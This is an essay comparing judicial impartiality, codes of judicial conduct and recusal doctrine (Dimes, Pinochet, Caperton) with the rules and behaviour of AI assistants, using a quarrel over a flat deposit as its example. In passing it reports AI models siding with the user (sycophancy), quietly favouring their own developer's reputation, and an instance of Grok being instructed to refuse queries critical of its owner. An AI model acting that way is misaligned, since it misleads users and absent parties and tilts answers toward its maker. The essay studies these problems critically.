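# Judicial impartiality, recusal and restraint as a model for AI judgment

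## What judicial impartiality is and why it is proposed for AI

Judicial impartiality is the requirement that a judge decide a case without favouring either party and with a mind open to their arguments. Legal systems protect it with rules that a judge must withdraw from a case in which she has an interest, not comment publicly on pending questions, hear both sides before deciding, and give reasons for her decision. Some of these rules are centuries old. Lawyers and AI researchers have recently begun to ask whether the rules could also guide AI systems, because people now bring those systems questions they might once have put to a judge, an arbitrator or a sensible friend.

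Suppose Ines and Rob are moving out of a flat they have shared for two years. Each paid £600 towards the deposit, and the landlord has kept £300 of the total, citing a burn on the kitchen worktop and the cost of cleaning the oven. Rob says that Ines burnt the worktop and should bear the whole loss. Ines says that the worktop was already worn out and that Rob never cleaned the oven. Rob describes the quarrel to an AI assistant and asks who is right.

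The assistant has heard only from Rob, in Ines's absence. Lawyers call this one-sided conversation an ex parte communication, and courts mostly forbid it. Rob is also the user, and language models tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If Ines gives the assistant the same facts tomorrow, she ought to get the same verdict, with a reason she can check. A judge would rule only on the £300, not on who was the better flatmate. If the dispute were about the fee on a payment app sold by the assistant's maker, a judge in the assistant's position would step aside. The comparison is imperfect because a court has to rule on this claim, whereas the assistant can ask for the check-in photographs or admit that it cannot tell.

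A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will probably continue with "time". The same simple mechanism lets models write, code and analyse. The developer, the company that trains the model and sets the rules for its behaviour, usually then fine-tunes it, which means training it further to be more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. The resulting product is an assistant, a model that responds to a user's requests in conversation. Developers also build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

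*Silent Arbitration* (2026) provides some evidence about what models do in situations like Rob's. It reports tests in which models received conflicting instructions from two people of equal authority. The models followed one person and dropped the other in 45% of responses, compromised in 30%, kept the two sets of instructions separate in 23% and refused in 2%. Across all pairs, the models favoured the two people almost equally, but within each pair they chose one more often than the other. A balanced average can therefore hide a regular preference for one person in particular conflicts. The models rarely mentioned the conflict in their ordinary answers, but pointed it out much more often when asked directly. The tests involved conflicting instructions rather than disputed facts, and the models included small or older ones, such as GPT-4o mini.

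*What Did They Mean?* (2026) is closer to the flatmates' situation. It examines 72 model responses to ambiguous situations between people, and only 9 left the uncertainty open. In 29, the model settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person had meant, either by building up the user's suspicion or by replacing it with another, equally confident account. The sample is small, but it illustrates why Ines would worry that a model could present Rob's own guess about the burn to him as a finding.

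### Three senses of impartiality

People who want an impartial answer may want different things. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002) offers a useful way to separate them. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state rule against judicial candidates announcing their views on disputed issues. Scalia complained that the lower court, the briefs and the codes of judicial conduct all used the word "impartiality" without defining it. He then set out three possible meanings.

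The root meaning of judicial impartiality is the absence of bias for or against a party, so that a judge applies the law to one litigant as she would to any other. Most of the failures Scalia lists involve money or grudges, such as a judge who stands to gain financially by finding against one side, or who hears the case of someone who once sued him and won. A judge can hold a firm opinion about the law and still be impartial in this sense. If a judge thinks that tenants must pay for burns, a tenant with a burnt worktop will probably lose, but so would any other tenant with one.

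A much less common meaning of impartiality is having no preconceptions about the law, which would give both sides an equal chance of persuading the court on the legal points. Scalia thought this "neither possible nor desirable" in a judge. He borrowed William Rehnquist's argument, made thirty years earlier, that a justice who joined the Court with a blank mind about the constitution would show a lack of qualification rather than a lack of bias. Minnesota's constitution requires its judges to be learned in the law, and Scalia took that to exclude people with no views on it.

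Impartiality can also mean openness to persuasion. An open-minded judge may have preconceptions, but she considers opposing views and can change her mind. She guarantees each litigant some chance, though not necessarily an equal one, of winning the legal points. The Court did not decide how much weight this openness deserves in law, because it did not believe that Minnesota had adopted its rule to promote open-mindedness. As an example of a judge acting on long-held views, the opinion cites Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote the decision overruling a case he had criticised in a book before his appointment.

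A decision-maker with views can therefore be free of party bias and open to persuasion, but cannot be free of preconceptions. The same holds for a language model, which would be no use to Rob without what it learned in training about deposits, promises and ordinary wear and tear. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues similarly that neutrality in politics itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, so no system can be neutral about everything. The paper still treats neutrality as worth approximating, as people do in the media, universities and government.

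Scalia's distinctions are less clear than they seem. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, gave the example of a candidate who campaigns on an unbroken record of affirming rape convictions. Formally, that candidate has expressed a view on an issue, but the view always counts against the same kind of party, and Scalia conceded in a footnote that such speech may well show bias against parties. An assistant with a settled leaning on landlord-tenant questions would raise the same problem. Openness is also harder to recognise in a model than in a judge. When an assistant changes its answer after Rob objects, it may have responded to a good argument or merely to his displeasure, and the conversation can look the same either way. To tell which, one would have to know whether an equally good objection from Ines would have changed the answer as much.

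### Natural justice and independence

The two rules that English lawyers call natural justice are much older than *White*. No one may be a judge in their own cause (*nemo iudex in causa sua*), and a judge must hear the other side (*audi alteram partem*).

The standard illustration of the rule against judging one's own cause is *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852). The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had confirmed orders in favour of a canal company, and the landowner opposing the company then discovered that Cottenham held shares in it. The shares disqualified him whether or not they had influenced him, because the rule protects public confidence in the courts as well as the correctness of the result. The hearing rule requires that a person whose rights are at stake have notice of the case against them, a fair opportunity to answer it and the chance to present their own.

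Both rules also apply outside courts, to tribunals, arbitrators and public authorities whose decisions affect people's rights. How much they require depends on context, including the kind of decision and how much it matters to the person affected. An assistant that gives Rob its impression of the quarrel therefore owes Ines rather little, because its answer binds nobody. If Rob and Ines agree beforehand to pay whatever the assistant decides, Ines has a much stronger claim to be heard.

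Independence differs from impartiality, though people often confuse them, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *White* that the lower court had used the words interchangeably. Independence concerns a judge's relation to those who could reward or punish her, such as a government, an employer or an electorate, while impartiality concerns her attitude to the parties and the questions in the case. A judge with life tenure who hears her own brother's lawsuit is independent but not impartial. An elected judge may favor neither party and still know that voters can remove him for an unpopular ruling. The majority in *White* accepted that pressure as part of electing judges.

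An assistant could be impartial between Ines and Rob, but it is not independent of its developer. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order of authority in Anthropic's governing document for its assistant, Claude: Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on the model, then the users. (Rozenshtein, a law professor on leave, works at Anthropic.) The document also allows Claude to refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical. This freedom is a little like a judge's independence, except that the company that grants it also trains Claude. An assistant's dependence on its developer matters a good deal when a user's question is about the developer, but hardly at all in a quarrel over a worktop.

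### Three uses of AI judgment

A judge is a public official whose decision binds the parties whether or not they wanted her to decide. An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties agree to appoint to make a binding decision. A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement but cannot impose one. An adviser works for one client and has no duty to be even-handed toward the other side.

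Rob's assistant began the evening as an adviser. Like a solicitor, it can take its client's side, so it does nothing wrong by helping Rob write Ines a firm letter. When Rob asks it "who is right?", its role changes from adviser to judge, and Ines may never learn of the change.

The norms that apply to an AI depend on which of three ways it is being used. In one, a user asks an assistant for its opinion, for instance on whether rent control works or whether abortion should be legal. There are no parties to rule between, and the nearest judicial parallel is a judge's public silence on contested questions. Rozenshtein reports that Anthropic's document prescribes "professional reticence" here, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* allows that people may instead prefer models that express a political opinion.

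Rob's request is an example of another use, in which someone asks an assistant to settle a dispute. At least two people now have something to lose, so it becomes more important that the assistant has no bias for or against a party and hears the other side. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that an AI arbitrator could also handle business disputes faster and at lower cost, and could help where the parties cannot find a human both accept as impartial.

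Finally, a court or tribunal may use a model in its own work. The rules on fair hearings then apply directly as law, so no analogy is needed. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges in earlier studies by Spamann and Klöhn. Experimental materials had an advantage over published cases, because the outcomes of published cases might already have been in the model's training data. The model applied precedent correctly, but the paper concludes that whether this made it a better or a worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

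Practitioners have tended to distinguish between court work that AI can do and work it should not. A paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) proposes a way to identify which parts of the judicial process can use high-performing models without violating due process. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts AI for managing information and summarising large volumes of material, but not as a replacement for the human who decides, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

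### Why the judge appeals as a model

Caputo argues that AI models in general, not only those used in courtrooms, are closely analogous to judges. In his simplified picture, a judge starts from the rules, looks for the pattern in earlier cases and extends it to the new one. Where several extensions fit equally well, she chooses among them by values such as justice. A model extends patterns from its training data, and its developer adds principles to steer it where the most probable answer is not the one people want. In both cases, people write rules or principles in advance to try to constrain a powerful decision-maker in situations nobody has foreseen. This similarity in method does not by itself establish that an assistant should step aside, keep silent or hear the other side, because those duties depend on what the assistant is doing and for whom.

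Judges also serve people who disagree, often deeply. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that people reasoning about law can agree on a result, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Two people with opposed theories of responsibility might both accept that whoever burns a worktop should pay for it. Rozenshtein sees a similar aim in Anthropic's document, which he compares to John Rawls's political liberalism, the attempt to find principles that citizens with different worldviews can all accept. He doubts how widely this approach can work, because Claude's users live all over the world and hold radically different values, and Anthropic concedes that its framework is not fully neutral. A judge has an easier task because a single body of law binds both parties before her, whatever they believe.

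The comparison is more urgent because one developer's rules shape the answers that a great many people receive in the same week. A bias too slight for Rob to notice could tilt many quarrels the same way.

Another reason for the proposal is trust. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) argues that people view AI more favourably when it enforces norms that others have set, although earlier research suggests that they consider it ill-suited to moral decisions. Enforcing norms calls for impartiality, consistency and traceability, which the paper says people often attribute to AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites the Albanian government's claim to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement as part of its anti-corruption reforms. The paper suggests that the public sees human officials as carrying a "baggage" of relationships and interests that machines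 do not, but adds that biased algorithms and unexplained refusals make this less true than many would expect.

All of this is evidence about what people believe about AI, which can gain a reputation for impartiality more easily than it can become impartial. Trust in judges also rests on more than their character. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that legal principles bind them, the losing party can appeal, and others can hold them responsible for misconduct or gross error. Ines has no such recourse if the assistant finds against her, but she can ask again in her own words on her own phone, and she may well get the answer she wants.

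## Codes of judicial conduct and their translation into rules for AI

A code of judicial conduct sets out what judges owe the people who come before them. A complete code names a general value, such as impartiality, and lists specific duties that follow from it. It also gives a test for whether a judge has broken a duty and provides for a body that can act if she has. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 code has no such body, and enforcement is also the weakest part of the rules that AI developers publish for their models.

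### How a judicial code is built

The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct (2002) are the nearest thing to an international code for judges. The *Commentary on the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2007) traces them to a meeting of senior judges in Vienna in 2000. Surveys and official inquiries had found that people in many countries were losing confidence in courts they saw as corrupt or partial.

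Judges from common-law countries, where earlier decisions make up much of the law, wrote the first draft. Judges from civil-law countries, which rely more on comprehensive statutes, then objected to several parts of it. They disliked the word "code", which suggests something exhaustive to lawyers in continental Europe, and the final title uses "principles" instead. They also questioned a statement that the real source of judicial power is public acceptance of judges' moral authority, arguing that it is the constitution. No constitution gives an AI assistant power over Rob and Ines, so its verdict has only the authority they choose to give it.

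The finished document has six values: independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. Impartiality requires a judge to decide without favour, bias or prejudice, and to behave in and out of court in a way that keeps public confidence. She must arrange her affairs so that she seldom has to withdraw from a case, and avoid comments that could affect a case she may hear. She must withdraw when she cannot be impartial, or when a reasonable observer, imagined as a fair-minded and informed outsider, might think she cannot. The drafters left enforcement to each country's judges because they wanted standards that courts could uphold without the government or parliament stepping in.

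The Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019) comes from the policy-making body of the U.S. federal courts, which first adopted it in 1973. It has five general canons with more detailed rules beneath them. Most provisions use "should", but the rule on disqualification uses "shall". A judge who is unsure what the code requires can ask a committee for an advisory opinion.

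The code can also supply the standard for complaints under a 1980 federal statute that lets anyone complain about a federal judge. The chief judge of the regional circuit reviews the complaint first, and a council of judges can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop sending her new cases. According to the Judicial Conference, whether a breach deserves discipline depends largely on its seriousness, the judge's intent, any pattern of misconduct and the harm done. A litigant who merely thinks the ruling was wrong has to appeal instead.

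None of this covered the Supreme Court, whose members had no written code until November 2023. They said they issued one to dispel the "misunderstanding" that they considered themselves free of any ethics rules. The code uses "should" even for disqualification, and obliges a Justice to sit unless disqualified (Supreme Court, 2023). Each Justice decides alone whether to withdraw, and the code provides no way to complain.

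*What's Missing from the Supreme Court's Ethics Code* (2023), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected to both the code's softer wording and its lack of enforcement. The lack of enforcement probably matters more. The Justices say they follow the same recusal statute as other federal judges, and that statute says "shall", but nobody can overrule a Justice who misapplies the statute or the code. The Brennan Center still saw some value in the Justices' signatures, which let the public hold them to something specific they had agreed to.

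### The duties, one by one

The table below lists the main judicial duties and protections that bear on impartiality and restates them as rules for an assistant. Some transfer directly, some need a substitute, and others have no clear counterpart.

| What the codes expect of a judge | Rule for an assistant | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without favour or prejudice | Reach the same verdict on the same facts, whichever party is the user | Direct |
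| Treat everyone in court with patience and respect | Describe the absent party as respectfully as the user, and do not guess at bad motives | Direct |
| Keep an open mind until the end | Ask for missing facts before giving a view, and change the view only for a reason | Direct |
| Ignore public clamour and fear of criticism | Keep to a sound answer when the user dislikes it | Direct |
| Avoid private contact with one party | Point out that only one side has spoken | Substitute |
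| Make no comment on a case she may hear | Give neither party a forecast if both have agreed to accept the assistant's decision | Substitute |
| Withdraw when a reasonable observer might doubt her impartiality | Disclose the developer's interest and suggest an independent source | Substitute |
| Keep track of her finances and sell what causes conflicts | None for the assistant; the developer keeps sales goals out of training and instructions | Substitute |
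| Hold office securely | None; the developer can retrain or retire the model | No clear counterpart |
| Accept limits on her friendships, clubs and politics | None; a model has no life outside its work | No clear counterpart |
| Answer personally for misconduct | None; a sanction can only fall on people or companies | No clear counterpart |

The rules that transfer directly to AI all concern how a judge treats the people in front of her. UNODC lists signs of bias, including slurs, jokes based on stereotypes, irrelevant remarks about personal characteristics, and a look of disbelief. Most of these can occur in text. UNODC also warns against a judge taking over the questioning and then basing her decision on what it produced, because she becomes advocate, witness and judge at once. An assistant can easily make the same mistake. It might suggest to Rob that burns usually come from carelessness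 and, once he agrees, treat Ines's carelessness as established.

The duty to keep an open mind allows for general rules. UNODC gives the example of judges who announce that they will send everyone convicted of a certain offence to prison. A defendant could usually have such a judge disqualified, because she has made up her mind before hearing the case. A developer's published rule that whoever burns a worktop should pay for it would be more like a statute than like the judges' announcement, provided the assistant still kept an open mind about who burnt the worktop in a particular dispute.

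AI needs a substitute for recusal because a judge who withdraws can usually leave the case to a colleague, while another copy of the same model would have the same conflict if it involved their developer. Disclosure alone would not meet the standard for judges. Under the Judicial Conference's rules, a judge with a financial interest in a party cannot stay on the case just by disclosing it, even if everyone agrees, though she can sometimes sell the interest and stay. A model has nothing to sell, and it may lack current information about its developer's investments because companies keep making deals after training ends. The duty to control finances therefore has to fall on the developer, which knows its own investments and decides what the model learns to pursue.

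An assistant's lack of secure tenure looks more serious. UNODC holds that a judge without independence cannot be impartial in the institutional sense. No commercial assistant meets that standard, though the developer has no stake in a quarrel like Rob and Ines's. The lack of a private life is mostly an advantage, because an assistant has no old friends among the litigants and no club memberships that might suggest bias.

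### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company's models should behave, resembles a judicial code in form. It sets out general aims and specific rules, and illustrates many of them with examples of good and bad answers, much as UNODC's commentary illustrates the duties of judges. It ranks instructions by authority instead of using "shall" and "should". Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation, but a user can set aside a "guideline" implicitly, for example by asking for a realistic pirate, which lifts the guideline against swearing. When two root principles conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction, which a court with a duty to decide could not do.

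One root rule forbids the model to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight and wonders about upgrading. The good answer compares the plans and says that the free one may well be enough, while the bad one urges the user to pay. OpenAI calls this a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the section to September 2025, and the notes on an update of August 18, 2026 mention no change to this rule.

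The Model Spec also forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes the passage, which counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. This demanding standard is closer to a judge's duty than to ordinary business honesty.

OpenAI protects objectivity less firmly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a default that users, or businesses that build products on the models, can override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI does promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, which are instructions it can add to a conversation. It encourages other businesses to follow the same principles but does not require them to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors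 back to the shop's own goods, and the assistant properly does so. This is normal for a sales assistant, but it makes the assistant a poor choice to settle a customer's complaint against the shop.

These rules describe a helper more than a judge. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the ideal model to a human assistant of high integrity who helps users make their own decisions. The absent party has only a small role. If a user has trouble with a peer, OpenAI allows the assistant to suggest ways of approaching that person, but forbids it to message them on its own initiative. Ines would probably welcome that rule, since few people want messages from a flatmate's AI assistant, but it means Rob's assistant can learn her side only if Rob provides it.

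Other developers have published less on conflicts of interest, according to Finke and Casper. Anthropic says it does not want Claude to favor the company's interests when deciding how to help users, though most of its discussion of even-handedness concerns politics. xAI describes its Grok models as "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral. DeepSeek and Meta mention efforts to reduce bias, but Finke and Casper found nothing about conflicts of interest from either company, or from Google or Alibaba.

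Even the fuller promises differ from a judicial code in what counts as a breach. OpenAI's promise about system messages concerns what the company does intentionally. A judge must withdraw if a reasonable observer might doubt her impartiality, even if she is in fact fair. A developer could keep its promise and still release a model that favours it because of an unplanned effect of training. Finke and Casper found that models from four of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, tended to treat their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies'. They leave open whether anyone intended this.

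### Who enforces the rules

A judge gives public reasons, a higher court can reverse her, and in serious cases other judges can discipline her. Testing is the closest thing a model has to routine supervision. In March 2026 OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The company interprets the results as showing real and broad improvement over time. It also says the Model Spec is partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind a new rule or teach something contrary to an old one, and it cannot cover every situation users will bring.

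Publishing the tests is useful, but the same company writes the rules, trains the model and marks the results. This is close to the Supreme Court's position in 2023, and the Brennan Center's mixed verdict also applies, since people outside the company have something specific to hold it to but no power to make it comply. When OpenAI finds that a model's behaviour departs from the Model Spec, it may correct the behaviour or change the document, whereas a trial judge who breaks a rule cannot cure the breach by rewriting the rule.

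Outside tests avoid part of this problem. The favouritism that Finke and Casper measured is too slight to notice in ordinary conversation and appears only when many answers are compared. A litigant can start a complaint against a judge with a single transcript, but much of the work of detecting such favouritism in models falls to researchers with the time and money to run experiments.

Only an auditor with access to the company's internal records can check some of its promises. Users may not know that a system message exists, so they cannot check whether one has compromised the model's objectivity. They also cannot read all of the model's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's models work through a problem in a hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI shows users at most a summary. OpenAI says it hides the text because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules and because competitors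 could learn from it. A judge's private deliberations are also hidden, but her published reasons are the official basis of her decision, and an appeal court can reverse the decision if those reasons are bad.

Incident reports can reveal such things afterwards. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's standing instructions, directing the model to refuse queries that turned up sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. News reports also exposed the undisclosed gifts and luxury travel that put pressure on the Justices to publish a code, and in both cases the public depended on someone noticing and choosing to speak.

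Regulation could make some of these duties binding. Finke and Casper point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services above competitors' comparable ones. A proposed California law would impose a similar ban. These rules would apply well to an assistant that recommends its maker's payment app over a rival's. They apply much less well when a user asks whether the maker behaved badly, because the answer may not rank anything.

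These arrangements include no equivalent of an appeal, which can change the result for the person who lost. Retraining a model can correct a fault in millions of later conversations, more than any appeal court can do with one judge, but it doesn't change the result of earlier ones. Suppose an assistant wrongly blames Ines in a dispute with Rob in March, and its developer fixes the underlying bias in April. Nobody tells Rob about the error, and Ines may already have paid him.

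## Recusal and the appearance of bias

Recusal, also called disqualification, is a judge's withdrawal or removal from a case because of an interest, a connection or bias. The party who asks for it seldom has to prove that the judge was unfair, and often only has to show that a reasonable observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. If a judge who should have been recused decides the case, a higher court can set the decision aside and give the losing party another hearing.

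### How a challenge works

Suppose Ines sues Rob over the £300, and the judge assigned to the case was once Rob's landlady. The judge should mention this herself before the hearing. If she says nothing and Ines finds out, Ines can ask her to step aside, but must do so promptly. A party who knows about a connection but waits for the verdict to complain usually loses the right to do so. Under the Justice Department's *Judicial Disqualification* rules, U.S. government lawyers need a senior official's written approval before they file a motion to disqualify a judge.

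In England and the United States, the judge usually rules on the recusal request herself. If she steps aside, a colleague takes over. If she stays and Ines loses, Ines can appeal on the ground that the judge should have stepped aside. If the appeal court agrees, it will normally order a new hearing before another judge, without needing to find that the judgment was wrong.

### Actual bias, interest and appearance

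Actual bias means that the judge is prejudiced for or against a party. Litigants rarely prove it, because few judges state their prejudices and nobody else can observe them directly.

In English law, a financial interest in the outcome automatically disqualifies a judge, as the Lord Chancellor's shares in the canal company did in *Dimes*. The House of Lords, then the highest court, set aside his orders. It then reviewed the ruling of the lower judge, who owned no shares, and found for the canal company against the landowner who had challenged the Lord Chancellor.

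American federal law is just as strict about money. Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code disqualifies a judge who knows that she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in a party, "however small", so even one share is enough. Shares she holds through a mutual fund don't count unless she helps manage the fund, because otherwise few judges with a pension could hear a case about a large company.

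The *Pinochet* case extended the automatic rule in England beyond money. In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled three to two that Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition over torture under his rule. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, a judge in the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity that Amnesty controlled.

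Hoffmann had no money at stake, and Pinochet's lawyers did not allege that he was actually biased. The House of Lords nevertheless set the decision aside, giving its reasons in January 1999. Amnesty was a party, and Hoffmann helped to run a body that promoted the same cause, so he had in effect judged his own cause. The court kept the rule narrow. It bars a judge who takes an active part in running an ally of a party, but normally not one who merely supports a charity. Seven other judges reheard the case and also ruled against Pinochet, though on far fewer charges.

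Apparent bias covers everything else that would make an informed outsider doubt the judge's impartiality. In the leading English case, *Sussex Justices* (1924), magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk, who gave them legal advice, belonged to the firm of solicitors representing the person who was suing the motorcyclist over the same collision. The clerk went with them when they retired to consider their verdict, though they said they had not consulted him. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted this but still quashed the conviction, because justice should "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

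### Four versions of the reasonable observer

Courts in many countries now decide whether a judge appears biased by asking whether a reasonable observer would suspect bias, but they differ on how strong that suspicion must be.

| Legal system | Source of the test | What counts as apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Section 455, in its 1974 form | The judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned" |
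| England | *Porter v Magill* (2001) | A fair-minded and informed observer would see "a real possibility" of bias |
| Canada | *Committee for Justice and Liberty* (1976) | An informed person would think it "more likely than not" that the judge would decide unfairly, even unconsciously |
| Australia | *Ebner* (2000) | A fair-minded lay observer "might reasonably apprehend" that the judge might not be impartial |

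The English courts had previously asked whether they themselves saw a "real danger" of bias. *Porter v Magill* changed the test to whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The case concerned an auditor who had called a press conference to announce his provisional view that the leaders of a London council had sold public housing to win votes. The House of Lords thought the press conference unwise but held that the observer would not see a real possibility of bias.

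Canada's wording of the test for apparent bias is the hardest for a challenger to satisfy. It comes from a dissent by Justice de Grandpré, who would have let the challenged official sit, but later courts adopted it. Australia's wording looks the easiest because it contains "might" twice. The High Court of Australia balanced this by requiring the challenger to identify what might lead the judge to decide the case other than on its merits, and then to explain how it could have that effect.

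If Rob was an ordinary tenant when the judge was his landlady six years ago, an observer applying the Canadian test would hardly think it more likely than not that she would treat Ines unfairly. Ines would also struggle under the Australian test, because she couldn't easily explain how an old tenancy would affect a ruling on a worktop. The connection would be obvious if Rob had left a burnt worktop behind in the judge's flat and they had quarrelled over his deposit, but then Rob would be the one objecting.

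*Ebner* also rejected automatic disqualification for a financial interest. In two cases, the judges owned or controlled shares in a large bank with a stake in the litigation. Australia's High Court let them sit because neither case could realistically have affected the value of the shares. An American federal judge with one share in a party would have had to withdraw or sell it. The American rule is easier to apply because it avoids the argument over each judge that the Australian rule requires, but it removes some judges whom no sensible person would suspect of bias.

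### *Caperton v. Massey*

The U.S. Constitution sets a minimum standard for recusal, which statutes and codes of conduct can exceed. For a long time, that minimum covered little more than judges' financial interests. In a 1927 case, a village mayor tried people for alcohol offences and received extra pay only when he convicted them. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the arrangement could tempt an average judge, though it accepted that many mayors would not let $12 a case affect them. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the Court applied the same reasoning to election spending.

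In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against Massey, a coal company, for fraud and for interfering with their contracts. Massey planned to appeal to the state's highest court, whose five justices are elected. In 2004 Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, backed a lawyer named Brent Benjamin against one of the sitting justices. He gave $1,000, the legal maximum, to Benjamin's campaign committee and almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the sitting justice. He spent just over $500,000 more on letters and advertisements. The total, about $3 million, was three times what Benjamin's own committee spent and more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won by 382,036 votes to 334,301.

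Caperton asked Benjamin three times to step aside, and Benjamin refused each time. In 2007 the court overturned the $50 million verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority. Two of the other justices withdrew before a rehearing. Photographs had surfaced of one of them on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's part in the election. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, picked their replacements. The court again overturned the verdict by three votes to two.

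The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, asked whether someone with a personal stake in the case had a "significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on it. He did not question Benjamin's belief in his own fairness. He compared Blankenship's money with the total given to the campaign and the total spent on the election, and considered its apparent effect on the result. Benjamin had won by fewer than 50,000 votes. The timing also mattered. The jury had reached its verdict before the election, so anyone could foresee that Benjamin would review a $50 million judgment against his biggest backer's company.

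Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that nobody could predictably apply a "probability of bias" test. He listed forty questions the majority had left open, including how much money is too much, whether it would matter if the case were worth only $10,000, how long a judge's gratitude lasts, and whether she also bears a grudge against people who spent heavily to defeat her. He also doubted the majority's reading of the election. Benjamin controlled none of the money except the $1,000. A group with large contributions from plaintiffs' lawyers had spent about $2 million against him, and all but one of the state's major newspapers had endorsed him.

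The majority answered that the facts were extreme and that its earlier recusal decisions had not produced a flood of claims. That does not help a lawyer predict whether a judge must recuse when a client has spent $300,000 rather than $3 million, so Roberts was right that the majority's standard was unpredictable. But the older constitutional rule he preferred would have let a litigant spend any amount on choosing his judge, as long as the judge had no financial interest in the case. Roberts would have left the matter to state law, and West Virginia let Benjamin decide for himself whether to recuse.

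West Virginia's court reheard the appeal in 2009, with a retired judge in Benjamin's place, and ruled for Massey by four votes to one. Like the landowner in *Dimes*, Caperton got a fairer hearing but still lost.

### Why appearances count, and the case against them

Recusal rules look at appearances mainly because actual bias is hard to prove. Kennedy pointed out that a judge who examines her own motives may misread them, and that other people cannot easily check her conclusion. An objective test avoids this problem because nobody has to establish what her motives were. It also lets her withdraw without admitting bias, which probably makes withdrawing easier.

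Recusal also protects trust in the courts. Courts depend on losers to accept their decisions, and a loser who learns that the judge sat on the board of the other side's ally has good reason not to. Even if the judge was fair, the loser cannot know it, so a court that ignored the connection would give the loser no grounds for trust.

The main objection is that such a rule rewards litigants for raising suspicions. Benjamin argued that a standard based on appearances would expose courts to "supposition, innuendo, half-truths, and partisan manipulations". Justice Antonin Scalia, in his own dissent in *Caperton*, predicted that lawyers would use the new claim as a tactic and bill many hours for it. A challenger risks fairly little and may gain a delay or a friendlier judge. Roberts feared that a stream of unfounded accusations would harm public confidence more than an occasional failure to withdraw.

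Courts test for the appearance of bias by asking how a hypothetical observer would see the case, and they assume an observer who is not easily alarmed. English judges describe her as neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, and say she hears both sides before making up her mind. Actual public opinion doesn't settle the question. When Caperton submitted a poll in which over 67% of West Virginians doubted that Justice Benjamin would be fair, Benjamin dismissed it as a "push poll", meaning one designed to influence the people who answer it.

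Judges decide what this imaginary person knows. If they assume she understands how judges train themselves to put old acquaintances out of mind, she will worry much less than Ines's friends would. With enough of this knowledge, she will think like a judge instead of an outsider. Charles Geyh, a law professor, raises a version of this problem in SCOTUSblog's *The new SCOTUS Code of Conduct* (2023). The Supreme Court's code describes the observer as unbiased, reasonable and aware of all the circumstances, but leaves out earlier guidance that she is not a judge. Geyh thinks this matters because outsiders are less willing than judges to believe a judge is impartial.

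### The duty to sit and the rule of necessity

A judge who withdraws too readily also leaves her colleagues with the awkward cases and lets parties get rid of judges they dislike. Many courts therefore recognise a duty to sit, which obliges a judge to hear the cases assigned to her unless she has a proper ground for withdrawing. In close cases this duty conflicts with the appearance test, and Congress tried to do away with the duty when it rewrote Section 455 in 1974.

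The rule of necessity lets a disqualified judge sit when no qualified judge is available. It applied even in *Dimes*, where the landowner could not appeal to the House of Lords until the Lord Chancellor had signed a formal order. Nobody else could sign it, so his signature was valid despite his shares. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over their own pay. Every federal judge had a financial interest in the outcome, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case anyway.

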